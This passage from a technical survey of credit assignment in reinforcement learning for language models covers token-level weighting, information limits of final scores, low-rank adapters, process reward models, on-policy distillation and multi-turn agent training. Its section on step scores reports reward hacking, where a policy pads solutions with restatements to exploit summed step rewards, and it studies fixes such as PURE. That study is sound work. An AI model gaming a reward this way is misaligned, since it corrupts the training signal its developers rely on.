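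$$W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

The links leaving a token now sum to 1, and links to abandoned ideas drop to zero. FlowTracer then sends one unit of flow from the prompt through this network and multiplies the credit of the top 40% of tokens by 1.5.

To test whether high-flow tokens matter, Dong and colleagues blocked later tokens from drawing on a chosen 20% of tokens and let the model regenerate the rest. The final answer changed in 45.9% of cases when the blocked tokens were high-flow, 29.5% when they were random and 14.9% when they were low-flow. This is causal evidence that high-flow tokens influence the answer, but it doesn't show that they deserve more credit. Many of them are punctuation marks and line breaks, and a token that the policy writes every time has zero advantage, however much blocking it disrupts the calculation.

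The flow measure doesn't behave like credit in training either. When Dong and colleagues weighted tokens in direct proportion to their flow, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 28.7%, compared with 37.1% for GRPO. The 1.5 multiplier gave 39.4%, but a multiplier of 2 gave 33.3%. They report these trials on the same benchmarks as the main results, so some of the gain over GRPO may come from choosing the best setting.

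| Tokens with extra weight, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics, 1K tokens | Mathematics, 8K tokens | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.1% | 44.8% | 52.6% |
| Random | 37.2% | 44.7% | 55.0% |
| High entropy | 37.3% | 44.5% | 57.7% |
| High flow | 39.4% | 48.6% | 63.2% |

Computing the flow added only 2.1 to 4.5% to the time of each update, so compute was nearly equal. Extra weight on high-entropy tokens made almost no difference in mathematics. That finding is somewhat uncertain because several baseline results look like copying errors. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the random and high-entropy methods have identical scores on all five benchmarks. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang et al., 2025) had reported clear gains for larger models from training only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy.

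### What an audit of 42 papers found

Zhang surveys 69 papers and audits how 42 of them report their experiments. The 42 aren't a random sample, so the audit's counts apply only to those papers.

| What the 42 papers report | Number |
|---|---|
| A comparison with a method that credits whole answers or attempts | 40 |
| A test that isolates the new credit method | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for both sides | 19 |
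| The extra cost of the credit method, as a direct figure | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Almost all the papers compare against a sensible baseline, but fewer than half fully match its budget, and another 21 match it only in part. Matching the budget matters especially here because many of the methods get finer credit by using extra samples or extra passes through the network, and a trainer could use the same resources for larger groups.

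Repeated training is even rarer in the papers on reasoning, with only one of 15 reporting it. Sampling many answers from one trained model, as Li and colleagues did, measures evaluation noise but not the variation between training runs. That variation can be large. Across Samanta and colleagues' three runs of GRPO with Qwen2.5-14B, the standard deviation was 1.5 points on olympiad problems and 16.7 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. A lead of two or three points from a single run could easily be due to chance.

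Zhang does not rank the methods because their models, data and budgets differ too much, and finds no systematic study of whether a fixed budget is better used for more answers or for finer credit. Zhang conjectures that finer credit becomes more worthwhile as tasks get longer. But sampled values also require more compute on longer tasks, because there are more boundaries to sample from and each continuation takes longer to generate.

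## How much does a denser training signal add?

Methods for finer credit assignment divide up the information already in the final scores. A trainer can also add feedback on each rollout, for instance from a model that grades every step or a stronger model that judges every token. One argument for this is that a single score carries very little information.

### At most one bit per answer

Information theory measures a message by how unpredictable it was. For a problem with pass rate $p$, a right-or-wrong score conveys on average

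$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per attempt. The maximum is 1 bit, at a pass rate of 50%. At 1% it is 0.08 bits, because nearly every attempt fails and another failure is no surprise. A model that sees the correct answer, as in pretraining, learns $-\log_2 p$ bits from it, which is more the less likely it thought that answer was.

| Pass rate | Bits from a score, on average | Bits from seeing the correct answer |
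|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.001% | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

The last row describes an untrained model guessing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Pretraining gives the model the right token, whereas a score almost always rules out only one wrong guess. If each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same computation, as scaling laws for language models suggest, a model trained from scratch on scores would spend most of its training in the lower rows.

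If the model's probabilities are accurate, seeing the correct answer is on average at least as informative as getting a score for a guess, even at pass rates above 50%, where the two formulas seem to show the opposite. At a pass rate of 90% they give 0.47 bits for the score and 0.15 for the correct answer, but the 0.15 applies only when the model's favourite answer is right. In the other tenth of cases the correct answer is far more surprising, which brings the average to at least 0.47 bits.

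The difference is starker per token, as Toby Ord calculates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Pretraining provides at most 16 bits per token at the start and about 3 once the model predicts most text well. A reasoning rollout of more than 10,000 tokens provides at most one bit in total, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, the figure is below a millionth of a bit per token.

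Ord cautions that these are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. Ord also notes that partial credit would raise the limit for scores, and that some bits are more valuable than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always worth knowing, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is not. Ord guesses that the low rate limits breadth more than depth, so training on scores improves a model a lot at the tasks it practises and helps less elsewhere.

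### Why a long gradient doesn't add information

With a fixed baseline, a score of 0 or 1 contributes at most one bit of information to an update, even though the update changes billions of parameters. The REINFORCE estimate is $\hat{g} = A\,s$, where $s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ depends only on the policy and the sampled text, so the trainer can compute $s$ before the verifier runs. The verifier affects only the advantage $A$, which has two possible values. The score therefore selects one of two updates that are both known in advance.

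Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) states this as an inequality. Let $R$ be the unknown scoring rule, $h$ the training so far, and $I$ the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Then

$$I(\hat{g}; R \mid h) \le I(A; R \mid s, h) \le H(A)$$

because no calculation on a message can add information to it. A reward model that outputs decimals has a higher ceiling than a verifier, though its last decimals are mostly noise.

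Sampling a group doesn't multiply the information by the size of the group either. Suppose a problem has a single correct answer and the eight attempts produce $M$ different answers. The scores can show which answer is right, or that none is, so they carry at most $\log_2(M+1)$ bits. That is 3.2 bits if all eight answers differ and 1 bit if they are all the same.

The inequality applies to policy gradient methods. Thinking Machines Lab points out that an algorithm that also learned to predict what its environment does next could extract more information from the same rollout. The inequality also does not limit how much a model's behaviour changes, since one bit can shift the probability of a whole way of solving problems.

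### Very small adapters

If training on scores has so little to store, a few adjustable parameters should be enough to store it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this testable. It freezes each of the network's weight matrices $W$ and trains a small addition to it. At rank 1, the smallest setting, the addition is the product of one column and one row of numbers:

$$W' = W + c\, b\, a^\top$$

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

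Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on MATH, rewarding only correct answers and using each group's mean score as the baseline. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the scores contained at most 320,000 bits, while the adapter had about 3 million parameters. Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on a larger and harder set of problems, also learned almost identically at every rank. In supervised training, by contrast, small adapters kept up with full training at first but then fell behind, the smaller ones sooner.

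DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on 5.3 million rollouts, which by the same count provide at most 5.3 million bits of information. The lab predicts that a small adapter could reproduce that training too.

Some tasks seem to need even less information than the one-bit ceiling allows. Training only 196 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B preserved 87% of the improvement on six mathematics benchmarks. At 32 bits each, those parameters hold 6,272 bits.

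These experiments show that a small change to the model is enough. They are weaker evidence that the score keeps the change small, since adapters also matched full training on supervised datasets of modest size. Adapter placement matters as well as capacity, because adapters attached only to the network's attention layers did worse than adapters elsewhere with about the same number of parameters.

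### Few bits about the right thing

The low rate of information is hard to reconcile with how fast this training works. A model can go from barely managing a task to nearly mastering it in a few hundred updates. Large gains sometimes appear within ten updates, far more than pretraining achieves in the same number.

One explanation is that the few bits in a score are all about whether a solution works, while predicting text also teaches a model about wording that has no bearing on success. By the time training on scores starts, the model already has the language, the facts and most of the skills, so it needs only a small, specific change. This also fits the tiny adapters and explains why learning from scores alone used to take millions of games or hours of play.

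This is a persuasive explanation of why few bits suffice, but it goes too far in treating the bit as pure signal. The score measures the right thing, but uniform credit applies it to every token, which adds noise that grows with the length of the answer.

When a model trains to imitate its own successful rollouts, every token has a target, but the model wrote those targets itself. The only outside information is which rollouts the verifier accepted, again at most one bit each. Policy gradients do better than this kind of imitation, which is another argument given for the view that dense feedback adds little. The comparison doesn't support that view, because testing it requires outside feedback on the steps or tokens.

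### Scores for every step

Process reward models offer such feedback on steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) traces their development to work on mathematics by Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023. Uesato's group compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers for school mathematics problems. Both led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but models trained on final answers alone more often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning.

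Lightman's group collected about 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps (PRM800K) and trained a process reward model on them. They used it to pick the best of many finished solutions to each problem. It picked a correct one for 78% of a sample of MATH problems, more than a reward model trained on final answers did. The model that wrote the solutions was never trained on the step scores, although researchers often cite this result in favour of such training. Selection is a less demanding test of a reward model because it only exposes the reward model to mistakes that happen to occur, while training pushes the model writing the solutions towards whatever the reward model overrates.

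DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and dropped them. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and human labelling didn't scale. The policy also learned to exploit the reward model, which then needed retraining. DeepSeek still found such models useful for ranking finished answers.

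Part of the exploitation comes from how a trainer combines the step scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common formula, which scores each step by the estimated chance of a correct final answer and adds up the scores, with optional discounting. In the earlier four-step solution, that chance was 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 after each step, so the sum without discounting is 3.1. If the model restates the problem ten more times at the start, each restatement adds 0.3 and the total rises to 6.1, though the solution is no more likely to be right.

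*Stop Summation* (2025) identifies summing the remaining step scores as the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. It introduces PURE, which uses the minimum of those scores instead, so extra steps can't raise the result and good steps can't offset a bad one. In its experiments, training with sums collapsed almost immediately, while training with the minimum matched the performance of training on verified answers in 30% as many training steps. The best model also used verified answers for about a tenth of its training, which suggests that the minimum didn't fully remove the problem.

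*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward for a step as the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. These logarithms are never positive, so padding can't raise the total, but skipping steps can. Ten careful steps, each with a 0.95 probability of being correct, total −0.51, while a single leap to the answer with a probability of 0.7 gets −0.36. The ten steps have a joint probability of 0.60, which should be compared with the leap's 0.7 only if both reach equally sound conclusions.

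Defining a step's credit as the change in value it produces avoids the padding problem, because a restatement doesn't change the chance of success and so gets no credit. But a learned scorer must then accurately estimate small differences between adjacent prefixes, which PPO's critic could barely do.

Work from 2026 mostly tries to keep the reward dependent on a verifier. *VeriGate* (2026) says process reward models may be biased, miscalibrated and open to exploitation, and focuses on how to add them to GRPO without losing the verifier's reliability. Posterior GRPO, a method for programming, rewards good reasoning only when the finished program is correct. This prevents a model from being rewarded for plausible reasoning that fails, but it also rules out partial credit even when every attempt in a group fails.

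*ConsensusBench* (2026) breaks the final check into intermediate results that a program can verify just as reliably, without judging the quality of the reasoning. Clay and colleagues' AIME experiment showed how much such checkpoints can add, at least when someone knows them in advance. PRIME instead infers step scores from final answers. This may distribute credit better, but its labels still contain only one bit per rollout.

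### A judgement for every token

On-policy distillation uses a second language model, the teacher, to assess the text that the model in training, the student, writes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a version that needs little change to an ordinary reinforcement learning program:

1. The student writes completions, as it would for GRPO.
2. The teacher reads each one in a single pass and reports the probability it would have given to every token.
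3. The trainer weights each token by how much likelier the teacher finds it than the student does.
4. The usual policy gradient update follows.

The weight that replaces the advantage is

$$w_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The average of $-w_t$ over tokens sampled from the student is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher at that prefix, so training reduces the divergence. Suppose the student gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The weights are −1.10, +0.85 and 0. When sampled, the student's most likely token becomes less likely, and the teacher's becomes more likely.

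Each weight leaves out the token's effect on later prefixes. The exact gradient of the divergence over whole completions would also count later disagreements, but Thinking Machines Lab found no practical benefit in including them. Without them, the student can train on unfinished rollouts. The method also needs no verifier.

In one example, the problem is to work out how many whole ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, treats it as arithmetic and gets it wrong. The teacher penalises the tokens that begin the misleading lines of reasoning most heavily. It doesn't penalise the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from the earlier tokens. Exact credit assignment would do the same, because the mistake has already happened by then.

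Under ideal conditions, the weight is the token's credit. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty, $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals the token's advantage. If the teacher is that policy and the student is still the reference model, $w_t$ is the advantage divided by $\beta$. The weights in a completion then sum to its final score minus a constant, all divided by $\beta$, so they spread the verifier's score across the tokens. A teacher with other tendencies, such as favoring certain phrases, also puts weight on tokens that don't affect success.

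### What the 50- to 100-fold saving measures

Reports of the method's efficiency compare it with different things.

| Result of distillation | Compared with | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 student rises from 55.0% to 74.4% on AIME 2024 | Reinforcement learning that reached 67.6% | About 10-fold in GPU-hours |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, after supervised training, rises from 60% to 70% | Extrapolated supervised training on 2 million prompts | 9- to 30-fold in computation |
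| Qwen3-8B-Base matches a version of itself trained on scores | The training that produced that version | 50- to 100-fold in computation |

The first row comes from the Qwen team, whose distillation run took 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab ran the experiments in the other two rows.

The largest saving came when the lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning with final scores, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. Reinforcement learning took 70 updates to reach its final level, while distillation reached it in fewer than ten. Each distillation update also used less compute because the rollouts were shorter and the batches smaller.

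This is close to the ideal case above. The teacher differed from the student only by what it had learned from scores, so its feedback directly identified the tokens where that learning mattered. But when the teacher's earlier training is included, making one model this way takes 1 to 2% more compute than reinforcement learning alone. Distillation saves compute when a suitable teacher already exists or will be used to train several students.

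The result also weakens the information argument. The teacher judges each of the thousands of tokens in a rollout, so if every judgement were as useful as a final score, the saving should have been a factor of thousands. Much of the dense signal must have been redundant or irrelevant to the task, which supports the view that the score's few bits are unusually valuable.

A denser training signal lets a trainer reuse prompts. When the lab distilled from 5,120 rollouts of a single mathematics problem, the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. A model trained repeatedly on one problem with only final scores often memorises the answer. A teacher's scores depend on the student's reasoning, so they vary between attempts even when the answer doesn't change.

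### Which teachers help?

A larger model isn't necessarily a useful teacher. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, gave a fixed set of checkable mathematics problems either to a 1.7-billion-parameter student or to a larger teacher, which then taught the student in two stages. The student first learned to match the teacher on the teacher's own solutions, then switched to on-policy distillation.

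| Training of the 1.7B student | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| 8B teacher without GRPO | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| 8B teacher after GRPO | 79.3% | 25.2% |
| Same teacher, on-policy part only | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| Same teacher, its own solutions only | 76.0% | 22.4% |
| 14B teacher after GRPO | 78.6% | 24.6% |

The second and third rows use equally dense feedback from teachers of the same size, but only one of the teachers had learned from final scores, and the results differ by 7.8 points on MATH. Distillation from the other teacher did worse than training the student directly on those scores. Llama models showed the same order: the 8B student reached 55.4% on MATH with a 70B teacher that hadn't trained on the problems, 59.8% with GRPO, and 62.1% with the 70B teacher after it had trained on them.

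These comparisons use the same number of labelled problems but not the same amount of computation. Training an 8B or 70B teacher takes far more computation than training the student, so the results apply where checkable problems are scarcer than computing power. The student also recovered only part of the teacher's ability. GRPO brought the 8B teacher to 88.4% on MATH and 47.7% on AIME 2024.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that distillation succeeds only if the student and teacher reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities beyond what the student met in its own training. A higher benchmark score alone is not enough. Teachers with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from the same family were indistinguishable to the student. Sang's group similarly found little difference between teachers that hadn't trained on scores, with the student reaching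 71.5% under an 8B teacher and 72.8% under a 14B one.

Compatibility between the student and teacher matters because the teacher scores only what the student writes. If the student almost never writes the tokens that the teacher prefers, the teacher gives mostly low scores, and a few extreme disagreements dominate the update. The warm-up on the teacher's solutions brings the two closer, and it added 1.7 points in the table.

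### A model as its own teacher

A separate teacher is unnecessary if the same model can judge better with more information. In self-distillation, the student answers the bare prompt, and the teacher is a copy of the model whose prompt also contains a reference solution or written feedback $f$. The weight becomes

$$w_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a program fails a test, and the error message shows that a loop ran one item past the end of a list. A verifier would return 0. With the message in its prompt, the model should assign a much lower probability to the faulty loop limit and about the same probability as before to the rest of the program. The message contains more than one bit of information, and comparing the token probabilities with and without it assigns that information to the right tokens. This comparison also provides a training signal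 when every attempt in a group fails and the scores tie.

The weight is only as reliable as the model's interpretation of the feedback. A weak model may fail to identify the mistake in the loop even when given the error message. A reference solution can also distort the weight. A model given the answer may be less likely to write checks or try alternatives, so the comparison may discourage steps that the student needs.

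OPPO's results suggest that such errors matter. OPPO compares the same two probabilities, with the correct answer as the extra information, but it beat GRPO on AIME 2024 only when the final score determined the sign of each token's credit. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues treat the choice of extra information as an open question and say it remains unclear when the dense signal helps and when it hurts.

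An older version of a model can also teach a newer one. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then brought instruction-following back to 83%, without the need to rebuild the rewards that had first produced it, and raised the document score to 41%.

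### Specialists first, then one model

Several developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, now use final scores and dense feedback at separate stages. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that trains specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, each with supervised examples followed by GRPO. The pipeline then combines more than ten specialists into a single student model by on-policy distillation. This step fully replaces the final round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks that combined the skills in the previous version.

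DeepSeek also changed the per-token loss. Scoring only the token the student sampled takes little compute but gives a noisy estimate of the divergence. In the three-token example, the divergence is 0.40, while the estimate from one sampled token is 1.10, −0.85 or 0. DeepSeek reports that this noise often made training unstable, so it computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary at every position. Storing the teacher's probabilities, more than 100,000 per token, would take too much memory. The system therefore saves the teacher's much smaller internal state and reconstructs the probabilities when needed.

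Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method. Twelve specialist models cover reasoning, tool use, and qualities such as safety and instruction following. Each prompt goes to one specialist, and the student learns to match that specialist's full distribution. The student receives no final score at this stage, so it needs only one rollout per prompt instead of a group, and there is no verifier to exploit. Upstage argues that adding a score would be largely redundant because each specialist's probabilities already reflect the rewards it trained on.

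Other recipes differ in detail. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash adds a final score to the teachers' token-level feedback. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, alternates between training specialists and combining them into a generalist.

Specialists are trained separately because training on several fields at once can improve one at the expense of another. *Replay, Don't Resample* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, web-style search and database queries. The model trained with GRPO on all three together averaged 52.5. A student of three GRPO-trained specialists averaged 58.1, and the specialists, each tested in its own field, averaged 59.3.

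In that comparison, the specialist route used more than four times as much computation as joint GRPO, which may account for some of its 5.6-point lead. Joint GRPO took 22 hours on eight processors. Training the specialists took 66.5 hours, and a distillation run with the task reward added took another 29.

Their other experiments come closer to isolating density. They saved every rollout and score from the specialists' training and had new students learn from these records in the original order, without writing anything themselves. Only the loss differed:

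| Training on the same saved rollouts | Average over the three fields |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.2 |
| Imitating every rollout | 57.5 |
| Final scores | 57.7 |
| Specialists' full distributions | 58.2 |
| Final scores and full distributions | 58.6 |

Training on dense feedback scored half a point higher than training on final scores, and combining the two added a little more. Gaps this small could easily change in a repeated run. Nearly all of the improvement came from the rollouts, which increasingly capable specialists had written, so even plain imitation taught the student much of what the specialists had learned. Presenting the rollouts in random order lowered the imitating student's score by 3.8 points, far more than any of the differences between the losses.

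### What a teacher can't supply

Distillation reaches its goal when the student matches the teacher. At that point every weight $w_t$ is zero, even on problems that both still get wrong. Upstage acknowledges this limit. Training on a final score would give the student room to surpass its specialists, but the company gave that up to make merging them simpler and more stable.

The student also copies the teacher's faults. In the study of saved rollouts, the search specialist had drifted into using up its search allowance, reaching the limit in about 60% of its rollouts. A student learning from it by on-policy distillation reached the limit in about 80%. Adding the task's own reward raised the average search score from 40.6 to 41.4. Thinking Machines Lab calls the distillation loss "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability, but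 that behaviour can include the teacher's faults.

A teacher that judges the student's own text also can't introduce something the student never writes. A model that knows nothing about a company's documents won't produce the relevant facts, so the teacher can't reinforce them. Supervised training has to supply those facts first.

The larger limit is that a teacher can only pass on strategies that have already been discovered, and the strongest model in a field may have no better teacher. The specialists in these pipelines gained their advantage through trial and error on final scores. A teacher's judgements can't give a student more information about the scoring rule than the teacher contains, by the same inequality that limits a gradient. But distillation delivers that information in a form that is much easier to learn from.

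A student model can benefit more from final scores after distillation. Sang and colleagues used an 8B teacher to train their 1.7B student on half of their problems, after which the student scored 75.4% on MATH. GRPO on the unused half raised this to 78.5%. The same number of updates on problems from the first half raised it only to 75.7%, so the gain came from new scored problems rather than longer training.

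## What changes when one score ends a long task with tools?

A language model works as an agent when a program runs the commands it writes in an environment, such as a command line, a website or a search engine, and returns the results to the model. In each turn of a rollout, the model writes some reasoning and a command, and the program adds the environment's output to the prefix. The rollout receives only one score, at the end.

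*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained to repair Python programs. The prompt contains a bug report. The agent can run shell commands, search and open files, and replace lines of code before submitting its work, which tests then score as 1 or 0.

Such rollouts are long. Zhang cites a software-repair setting in which rollouts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. In *SWE-agent* (2024), GPT-4 averaged 14.7 turns, counting only successful repairs. ALFWorld, a text simulator of household chores, allows up to 50 turns, which can take more than 20,000 tokens.

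### The policy gradient still works

Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has read and written before turn $t$, $a_t$ the text it writes in that turn, and $o_{t+1}$ the environment's reply. The probability of a whole rollout $\tau$ is

$$p_\theta(\tau) = P(o_0) \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The environment's probabilities don't depend on the model's parameters, so they vanish from the gradient of the logarithm:

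$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The bandit description no longer fits, but the REINFORCE formula still applies. The trainer multiplies the final score by the sum of the log-probability gradients of the model's own tokens. This doesn't require knowing how the environment works.

The trainer must mask the environment's tokens, so the model reads them but is not trained to predict them. Including them would bias the gradient. Subtracting a baseline adds no bias only because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over tokens sampled from the policy, and a tool's output comes from a different distribution. Without the mask, successful rollouts would also train the model to generate tool output, such as test logs.

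Uniform credit can train a useful agent. Golubev and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which solved 11% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, and often wrote badly formatted commands. Training the model to imitate 6,548 of its own successful rollouts raised this to 20%. DAPO, with ten rollouts per task, then raised it to 36% with a context limit of 65,000 tokens, and a second stage at 131,000 tokens reached 39%.

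The benefit of the second stage is doubtful. Golubev and colleagues tested the earlier model with the shorter limit, so some of the three-point gain may come from the longer limit. After the second stage, the success rate fell from 36.5% to 35.0% on one set of newer tasks and rose from 31.2% to 31.7% on another.

### Luck and hidden state

The environment's replies, like the agent's own choices, can change the chance of success. This adds a second sum to the earlier formula for the variance of the score on one prompt. If $V(h)$ is the value of history $h$ and $Q(h, a)$ its value after the agent writes $a$, the formula becomes

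$$\text{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q(h_t, a_t) - V(h_t)\right)^2\right]}_{\text{the agent's choices}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\left(V(h_{t+1}) - Q(h_t, a_t)\right)^2\right]}_{\text{the environment's replies}}$$

Suppose an agent always takes the best action, but a server failure ruins one rollout in five. About 83% of groups of eight rollouts then have mixed scores, although the decisions are equally good in every rollout. Dynamic sampling would keep all of these groups, and GRPO would reinforce the rollouts that avoided a failure and penalise the rest, making errors that cancel only on average.

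To reduce this noise, Golubev and colleagues ran each task's tests 50 times and removed tasks with inconsistent results. Most inconsistencies came from calls to outside services and rounding errors. But a test that wrongly fails 1% of the time still has a 61% chance of passing all 50 runs.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes how Upstage's training system logs a reason for every failed rollout and excludes failures caused by the environment, such as a crashed container. If more than half of a group remains valid, the system duplicates valid rollouts to restore the group's size. Otherwise it discards the group. This works only if the system diagnoses failures correctly, because an agent that crashes its own machine by filling the disk should still be penalized.

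An agent sees the output of its commands but not every file and running process. This hidden state makes it harder to estimate values by restarting from the middle of a rollout, because feeding the transcript back to the model doesn't bring back a deleted file. A trainer can save and restore a simulated machine, but not a live website.

Zhang proves that text records alone may not show whether an action helped or hurt. In the proof, a hidden coin flip determines the action, and every recorded attempt succeeds. These records are consistent with the action helping and with it hurting. The policy gradient remains valid because an agent in training chooses its actions from the recorded text and fresh random numbers, so the hidden state can influence its choice only through that text. The problem arises with incomplete records, such as logs of people who could see more than the log contains.

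A long rollout also puts more decisions under one score. If a bad tool call at turn 3 ruins the task, dozens of sensible later calls get the same penalty. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns than in a single-turn task. That estimate counts a whole answer as one action, but the earlier variance calculation showed that the ratio depends on the number of separate choices. A long mathematical solution also contains many choices, so the true difference is probably smaller.

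### Does GRPO become biased over several turns?

Mishra and colleagues call GRPO inherently a single-turn method because its baseline estimates only the value at the start of the task. If $r_k$ is the reward at turn $k$, they give the resulting error at turn $t$ as

$$\text{Bias}_t = \sum_{k<t} r_k + V(h_t) - V(h_1)$$

and conclude that it grows linearly with the number of turns. With a single final score of 0 or 1, the sum of past rewards is zero and the difference in values can't exceed 1, so linear growth would require rewards along the way.

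As noted earlier, this error in the advantage acts as another baseline and leaves the gradient unbiased. Suppose a task has a 50% chance of success at the start, and a good first turn raises it to 90%. The agent now chooses between two actions:

| Action | Probability of choosing it | Chance of success | True advantage | Average weight with baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
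| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |

Both weights are 0.4 too high, and the worse action gets no penalty on average. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to A's logit is 0.2 when the agent picks A and −0.8 when it picks B. The expected updates are therefore

$$\text{true advantages:}\quad 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times (-0.8) \times (-0.4) = 0.08$$

$$\text{starting baseline:}\quad 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times (-0.8) \times 0 = 0.08$$

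The extra 0.4 cancels because it's the same for both actions. Mishra and colleagues prove the general rule earlier in the same paper. Real bias in agent training comes from other sources, including GRPO's normalisation, unmasked tool output and rollouts from outdated policies.

### Waiting for slow rollouts

Golubev and colleagues used synchronous training, in which every update waits for the slowest rollout in the batch. If 79 of 80 rollouts take ten minutes and the last takes an hour, processors that handle one rollout each are idle 82% of the time on average.

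Upstage instead trains asynchronously, generating rollouts and updating the model on separate processors. Whenever enough rollouts have finished, the trainer updates the model. The system then briefly pauses the unfinished rollouts, installs the new parameters and continues the rollouts with the new policy. One rollout can therefore contain text from several versions of the policy.

Older tokens are less representative of what the current policy would generate, so the system records which version of the policy generated each token and with what probability. It masks tokens that are more than a set number of updates old and drops a rollout if too few recent tokens remain. It also masks any token whose probability has changed too much in either direction, whereas PPO's clipping would keep some of these.

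The masks limit credit assignment. The oldest tokens in a rollout come from its first turns, where an agent often chooses its approach. A very long rollout may therefore train the model only on the later turns that carry out that choice.

Short rollouts also finish first, so the first batches could contain too few long ones. If success varies with length, the model would learn from a biased sample. Upstage's system generates several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update and then draws each batch from the full range of lengths.

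### The echo trap

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a collapse they call the "echo trap", in which an agent improves at first and then settles into repetitive reasoning. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on three small games: a choice between slot machines, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Frozen Lake, in which the agent may slip as it crosses the ice. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter version on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Rollouts had at most five turns.

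In the slot-machine game, the model's early answers contained varied reasoning about the machines, but later ones repeated fixed phrases. The spread of scores within a group often shrank well before performance fell. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread dropped sharply at update 40, and the average reward collapsed at update 90. The model rarely recovered after the size of the gradient suddenly jumped.

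Zhang attributes the echo trap to noisy credit for whole rollouts. The experiments support that explanation only weakly. PPO's critic gives it finer credit than GRPO, yet PPO also collapsed. It collapsed later than GRPO on the slot machines and Sokoban but earlier on Frozen Lake. The slot-machine game has only one turn, so the collapse doesn't require long interaction. Neither method collapsed on WebShop, where the model was larger and started with more relevant knowledge. Small models practising narrow tasks may be especially vulnerable.

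Wang and colleagues' remedy combines a critic, looser clipping, and a filter that keeps only the prompts with the most varied scores. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% of prompts delayed the collapse from update 100 to 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it during the experiment. GRPO benefited less, perhaps because it already ignores groups with identical scores. In a game with slippery ice, however, some of the variation that the filter selects for comes from luck.

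### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Agents often return to the same place, such as a room or a page of search results. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these repeated visits to get finer credit without extra rollouts. Their method, GiGPO, works as follows:

1. Sample a group of rollouts for one task and compute each rollout's usual group advantage.
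2. Find every environment state that occurs more than once, within a rollout or across rollouts, and collect the actions taken there.
3. Give each action the final score, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for every remaining step, and subtract the average for that state.
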